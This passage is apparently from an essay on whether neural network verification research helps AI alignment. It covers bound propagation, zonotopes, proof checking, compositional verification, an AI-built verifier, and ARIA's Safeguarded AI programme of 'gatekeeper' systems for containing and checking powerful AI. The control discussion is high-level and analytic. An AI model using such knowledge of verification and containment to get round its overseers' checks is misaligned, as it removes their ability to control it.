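Most of the movement so far therefore came from fields that already had equations or engineering rules. Lyapunov published his stability theory in 1892, and power engineers knew the laws of their grids long before anyone trained a neural network on them. When the old language could not express a property directly, researchers worked around it, for example by building sines and cosines into the network for the electrical grid. Better languages made such properties easier to state and less ambiguous. The benefit may grow, since version 2.0 is only a few months old, and it should be greatest for comparisons between networks.

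Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally like a single language for training, specification and proof, but consider well-defined interfaces between existing tools more realistic in the short term. They acknowledge that a unified language would not solve the problem of carrying a proof from real quantities to vectors. It would move that work into the functions that convert one into the other. The car's conversion is (s + 4)/8, which anyone can check, but the conversion for a sentence is itself a trained language model, and nobody has formally stated what it would mean for that model to be correct.

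## What has been reused outside robustness

Robustness verifiers could help with alignment even if local robustness never develops into a property that alignment needs. So far, most of the reuse has come from people who already worked on verification, and there is little sign of outsiders choosing an existing verifier because no other tool would work.

### Language models

In 2020, Shi, Zhang and colleagues extended bound propagation to transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) still cites. The main obstacle was the products in attention. Suppose the two factors of a product, p and q, each lie between 1 and 2. Then (p − 1)(q − 1) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

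pq ≥ p + q − 1.

The right-hand side is linear, so a verifier can carry it through the following layers as it does the straight lines that bound a ReLU. The bound is exact when p or q is 1, but at p = q = 2 it gives 3, while the product is 4. Halving both ranges would cut the largest error to a quarter, which is why these methods do best on very small changes.

All five authors also worked on auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds inside α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that it now handles convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, so a researcher with a new kind of network rarely has to derive bounds by hand. SuperSimple, the minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA and still finished ahead of four other verifiers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts the library to run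 on several GPUs, because memory limits the size of the networks it can handle. Engineers originally developed both techniques to train very large models.

Other researchers have reached language models with zonotopes, the slanted boxes behind the fairness certificates described earlier. A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the worked example at ε = 0.3, the inputs are x1 = 1 + 0.3a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.3b. One hidden unit follows exactly, and the other needs a new symbol c for the error of replacing its ReLU with a straight strip:

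h2 = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.3b
h1 = 0.504 + 0.275a − 0.275b + 0.046c

Subtracting gives y = 0.996 + 0.025a + 0.575b − 0.046c, which is never below 0.35. The same symbol a represents x1 in both units, so most of its effect cancels. Plain intervals can't represent this shared dependence on x1.

Robustness researchers adapted zonotopes from earlier verification work. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard introduced them in 2005 to check systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and Gehr and colleagues applied them to neural networks in 2018. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues extended them to transformers in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021).

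The uses closest to alignment are in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field often replace part of a language model with a simpler stand-in, then check on examples that the model still behaves the same way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA to test such replacements in GPT-2 and other language models. The problem it gives CORA has the form

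for all x′ in X: Φ(x′) is not in S.

To compare two models, one can let Φ compute the difference between their outputs and let S contain every difference that is too large. This is about the best example of what the stepping-stone view predicts, since an existing verifier helps answer a question alignment researchers already had. But robustness research deserves only part of the credit, because CORA was created in 2015 to analyse continuous and hybrid systems.

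*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about a single input to all inputs near it. One experiment tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the vectors representing a text change by up to 0.002. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is too large for the method to analyse in full, so it builds detailed bounds for only some of them. It also multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 texts. Raising the factor to 2 eliminated the false certificates found in testing but lowered the share of texts certified to 40%.

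The GPT-2 result isn't comparable to the competition results, even though GPT-2 is about 1,600 times the size of the larger transformer classifier in the competition. It therefore doesn't show the growth that sceptics have been asking to see. Researchers chose the safety factor because tests found no further errors, which is not a proof, and finding no failures on 50 texts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The embedding gap also remains.

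Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, September 2026), which works toward an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, with rules for passing them through a network.

Even with better shapes, someone would still have to choose which inputs to cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every one. Bound propagation avoids this limit because it reads the weights, but it still needs a compact description of the input set. The paper recommends sets that a grammar or a logical formula can define. Such sets would suit a model that reads forms or commands much better than one that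 holds conversations.

The paper also rejects the shortcut of capping how fast a model's output can change with its input. Such caps become very pessimistic over many layers, and they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a model needs to follow an exact procedure.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Marabou, the verifier used in the crosswind proof, can return a proof along with its answer. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a separate checker for these proofs in the theorem prover Imandra.

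The method relies on Farkas's lemma. If a set of linear conditions contradict one another, the lemma guarantees that someone can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a plain falsehood, such as 0 ≥ 0.4. The worked example needs very little. To prove that y is positive, suppose that y is zero or less and look for a contradiction in each of the two cases, using the limits x1 ≥ 0.7 and x2 ≥ 0.2:

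- If x1 − x2 is zero or more, y = 2·x2. Taking the x1 limit zero times and the x2 limit twice gives y ≥ 0.4.
- If x1 − x2 is negative, y = x1 + x2. Taking each limit once gives y ≥ 0.9.

The certificate consists of the split and two pairs of multipliers, (0, 2) and (1, 1). Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Larger proofs have the same structure. The biggest search tree in the α,β-CROWN runs described earlier had 2,535 nodes and therefore 1,268 final cases, so a proof of this kind would contain 1,268 lists of multipliers.

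Desmartin and colleagues hope that theorem provers will call neural network verifiers as routinely as they already call general logic solvers. The crosswind proof could use the checker, so that readers would have to trust a much smaller program instead of Marabou's search.

Because nothing in the checker depends on robustness, it would work equally well on proofs of any property that a verifier can break into linear cases, including proofs found by the AI systems that Dalrymple hopes to use. However, it can't help people choose which property to prove.

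### Proofs in parts

Memory is also the motive for *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Duong, Shriver and colleagues. Their system, CoVeNN, cuts a large network into pieces and gives each piece to an ordinary verifier. For a network in two pieces, it needs a set H of intermediate values for which

for all x in X: first(x) is in H
for all h in H: second(h) meets the postcondition.

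Together these prove the property for the whole network, and the verifier never has to hold both pieces in memory.

The difficulty is choosing H. In the worked example at ε = 0.2, a box is enough because h1 stays between 0.1 and 0.9, h2 stays between 1.1 and 1.9, and any such pair gives y ≥ 0.2. At ε = 0.3 no box works, because any box that contains every real pair also contains the impossible pair that made interval bounds fail. H needs a slanted side to exclude that pair. CoVeNN searches for suitable sets by repeated refinement. It can use different verifiers, so it benefits when any of them improves.

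Engineers already reason this way about whole systems, as with the 40-metre requirement on a car's detector. An AI agent could in principle have similar contracts between the part that proposes an action and the part that approves it. But CoVeNN finds its sets from a postcondition that somebody has already written, and nobody can supply that postcondition for an agent.

### A verifier written in two months

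Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University entered the 2026 competition with vibecheck, a verifier they built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work took two months, and the agent mostly ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI system writes most of the code. Bak described the project in "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding", published in July.

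Ladner and colleagues give the scores. Each of the 24 regular benchmarks is worth up to 100 points.

| Verifier | Place | Points | Decided | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

Vibecheck got 97% of the winner's points and finished 465 points ahead of PyRAT, which a French research institute develops. It also came second in the extended track, with 574 points against 600. Bak's group also built nnenum, over about six years. Part of the difference between the two tools' results comes from hardware, since nnenum doesn't use a GPU, and from the number of benchmarks nnenum entered. Even so, two people and an AI agent built a leading verifier in one summer in 2026, a task that had seemed to require years of specialised programming.

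One conclusion is that early tool-building matters less than proponents of the stepping-stone view assume. Two people working full-time for two months would have spent four person-months, while the α,β-CROWN team has nine members and draws on papers going back to 2018. If alignment researchers ever need a verifier for a new kind of property, they could have an AI system write one then, and a decade of earlier work polishing code would have saved them a few months. Related work also suggests this. Gu, Singh and Singh are studying whether language models can write provably sound abstract interpreters, the programs that pass shapes through a network.

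By Bak and Wehbe's own account, vibecheck mostly uses methods that other people had already published: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets (a more flexible relative of zonotopes), integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes. They describe only the GPU-based branch and bound as "maybe new". The agent could also test its work, because the competition publishes its benchmarks and past results. Anyone writing a verifier can run it on thousands of questions and see where it disagrees with established ones. Bak, who has co-written the competition's reports since 2021, also had the experience to judge the program.

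The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different products of the field. Vibecheck is strong evidence that verification code has become easy to replace, but not that the algorithms or benchmarks have, since the agent had both from the start. A better test would be to give an agent a property for which nobody has published a method or test questions, which is the situation alignment researchers face.

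A good competition result also leaves some doubt about how vibecheck would do elsewhere. Participants proposed benchmarks from April to June and submitted their verifiers in mid-July, so the agent could have tuned the code to benchmarks it had already seen. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future years, which suggests other entrants have the same problem. The organisers would also have missed most of any false proofs among vibecheck's 1,947, for the reasons given earlier. Checkable proofs are more valuable when AI writes the code, because a user who can check each answer doesn't need to read the program.

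### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple's plan for proofs inside a world model became the largest public investment in connecting formal verification to AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed his Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original thesis, from early 2024, divided the programme into three parts: a language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates; AI systems trained to use them; and applications. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeeper" systems that verify what the AI does.

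Each part received funding in turn. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a budget of £14.2 million for the platform's infrastructure and the tools people would use with it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work in April 2025 on applications with quantitative safety guarantees. A further £18 million was to pay for the AI systems.

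That last part never went ahead. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected no team. Ordinary AI progress had been faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools.

ARIA then cancelled the next funding call for physical applications such as energy grids. The programme had aimed to show that people could use powerful AI through a narrow, verified channel instead of an open chat interface. That plan assumed developers might keep the most dangerous systems away from the public, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this assumption proved false. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser to the programme.

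Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, mostly by having AI agents write formally verified software. By December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can raise their ambitions as AI improves.

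The programme made these changes because of timing and politics. Nobody at ARIA concluded that proofs about AI behaviour are impossible, and the work on modelling languages continues. But the programme gave up what would have been the most informative demonstration, in which a capable AI system controls something physical under a proved bound on harm. It moved to software security, where specifications are much easier to write and formal methods had already succeeded. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter.

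Robustness methods have a small place in the new thesis. Ammann lists abstract interpretation and branch and bound among the kinds of certificate the toolkit should support, alongside certificates from control theory and logic solvers. She wants the toolkit to represent neural networks because some of the systems it describes will contain them, for example as controllers.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly and instead have the networks write verified programs. He reports success rates of 27% in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expects them to rise quickly. If this approach works, the finished product will contain no neural network and so won't need a neural network verifier. Hatfield-Dodds, however, expects such programs to perform worse than machine learning at what it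 does best. In that case, products will still contain networks that need to be verified.

### DeepMind's programme after 2019

The Robust and Verified group at DeepMind had a more direct influence. The 2026 certified-accuracy figures are for networks trained with MTL-IBP, a successor to the interval training of 2018. Three of the 2018 authors, Dvijotham, Bunel and Stanforth, helped develop it. In 2019, members of the group also applied interval bounds to text in which an attacker can swap individual symbols.

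The group made less progress on the progression of specifications that Kohli had described. One member's 2021 talk, *Neural Network Verification*, presents the aim as formal guarantees on input-output properties and the main challenge as finding algorithms that are both tight and scalable. Specifications learned from human feedback, which are in the last row of the group's table and are the closest to alignment, have not become a regular part of the field's work.

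### What else the researchers could have done

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what alignment lost, if anything, because these people worked on robustness. The odds in the 2021 career essay are about whether expertise in verification tools reduces existential risk, not what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. Dalrymple's decision about the £18 million comes closest to an explicit judgement, but he was comparing AI training with formal verification tools, and robustness research was not an option.

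How much alignment research lost to verification depends heavily on whose time and money went into it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge research offices of the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation, along with two companies that paid for the computers. These funders have their own reasons to want reliable networks in aircraft and other machines. There is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for alignment research, so the loss from most of the field's budget is probably small. The loss is larger when the money comes from a dedicated safety fund, or the time from someone who could work on either problem and cares mainly about alignment.

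For someone who joins the field for the sake of alignment, vibecheck lowers the expected benefit of writing another verifier. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that alignment researchers will one day need verifiers like today's. If early work saves them the two months it takes to have an AI system write the code, its expected benefit is about six days. If they would otherwise have to repeat the nine years of research since Reluplex, the expected benefit is about eleven months. The second figure is too high if AI systems can also rediscover the algorithms quickly, which nobody has tested. Either way, that person should expect to contribute more by working on properties that have no method or benchmark yet than by writing another verifier for the ones that do.
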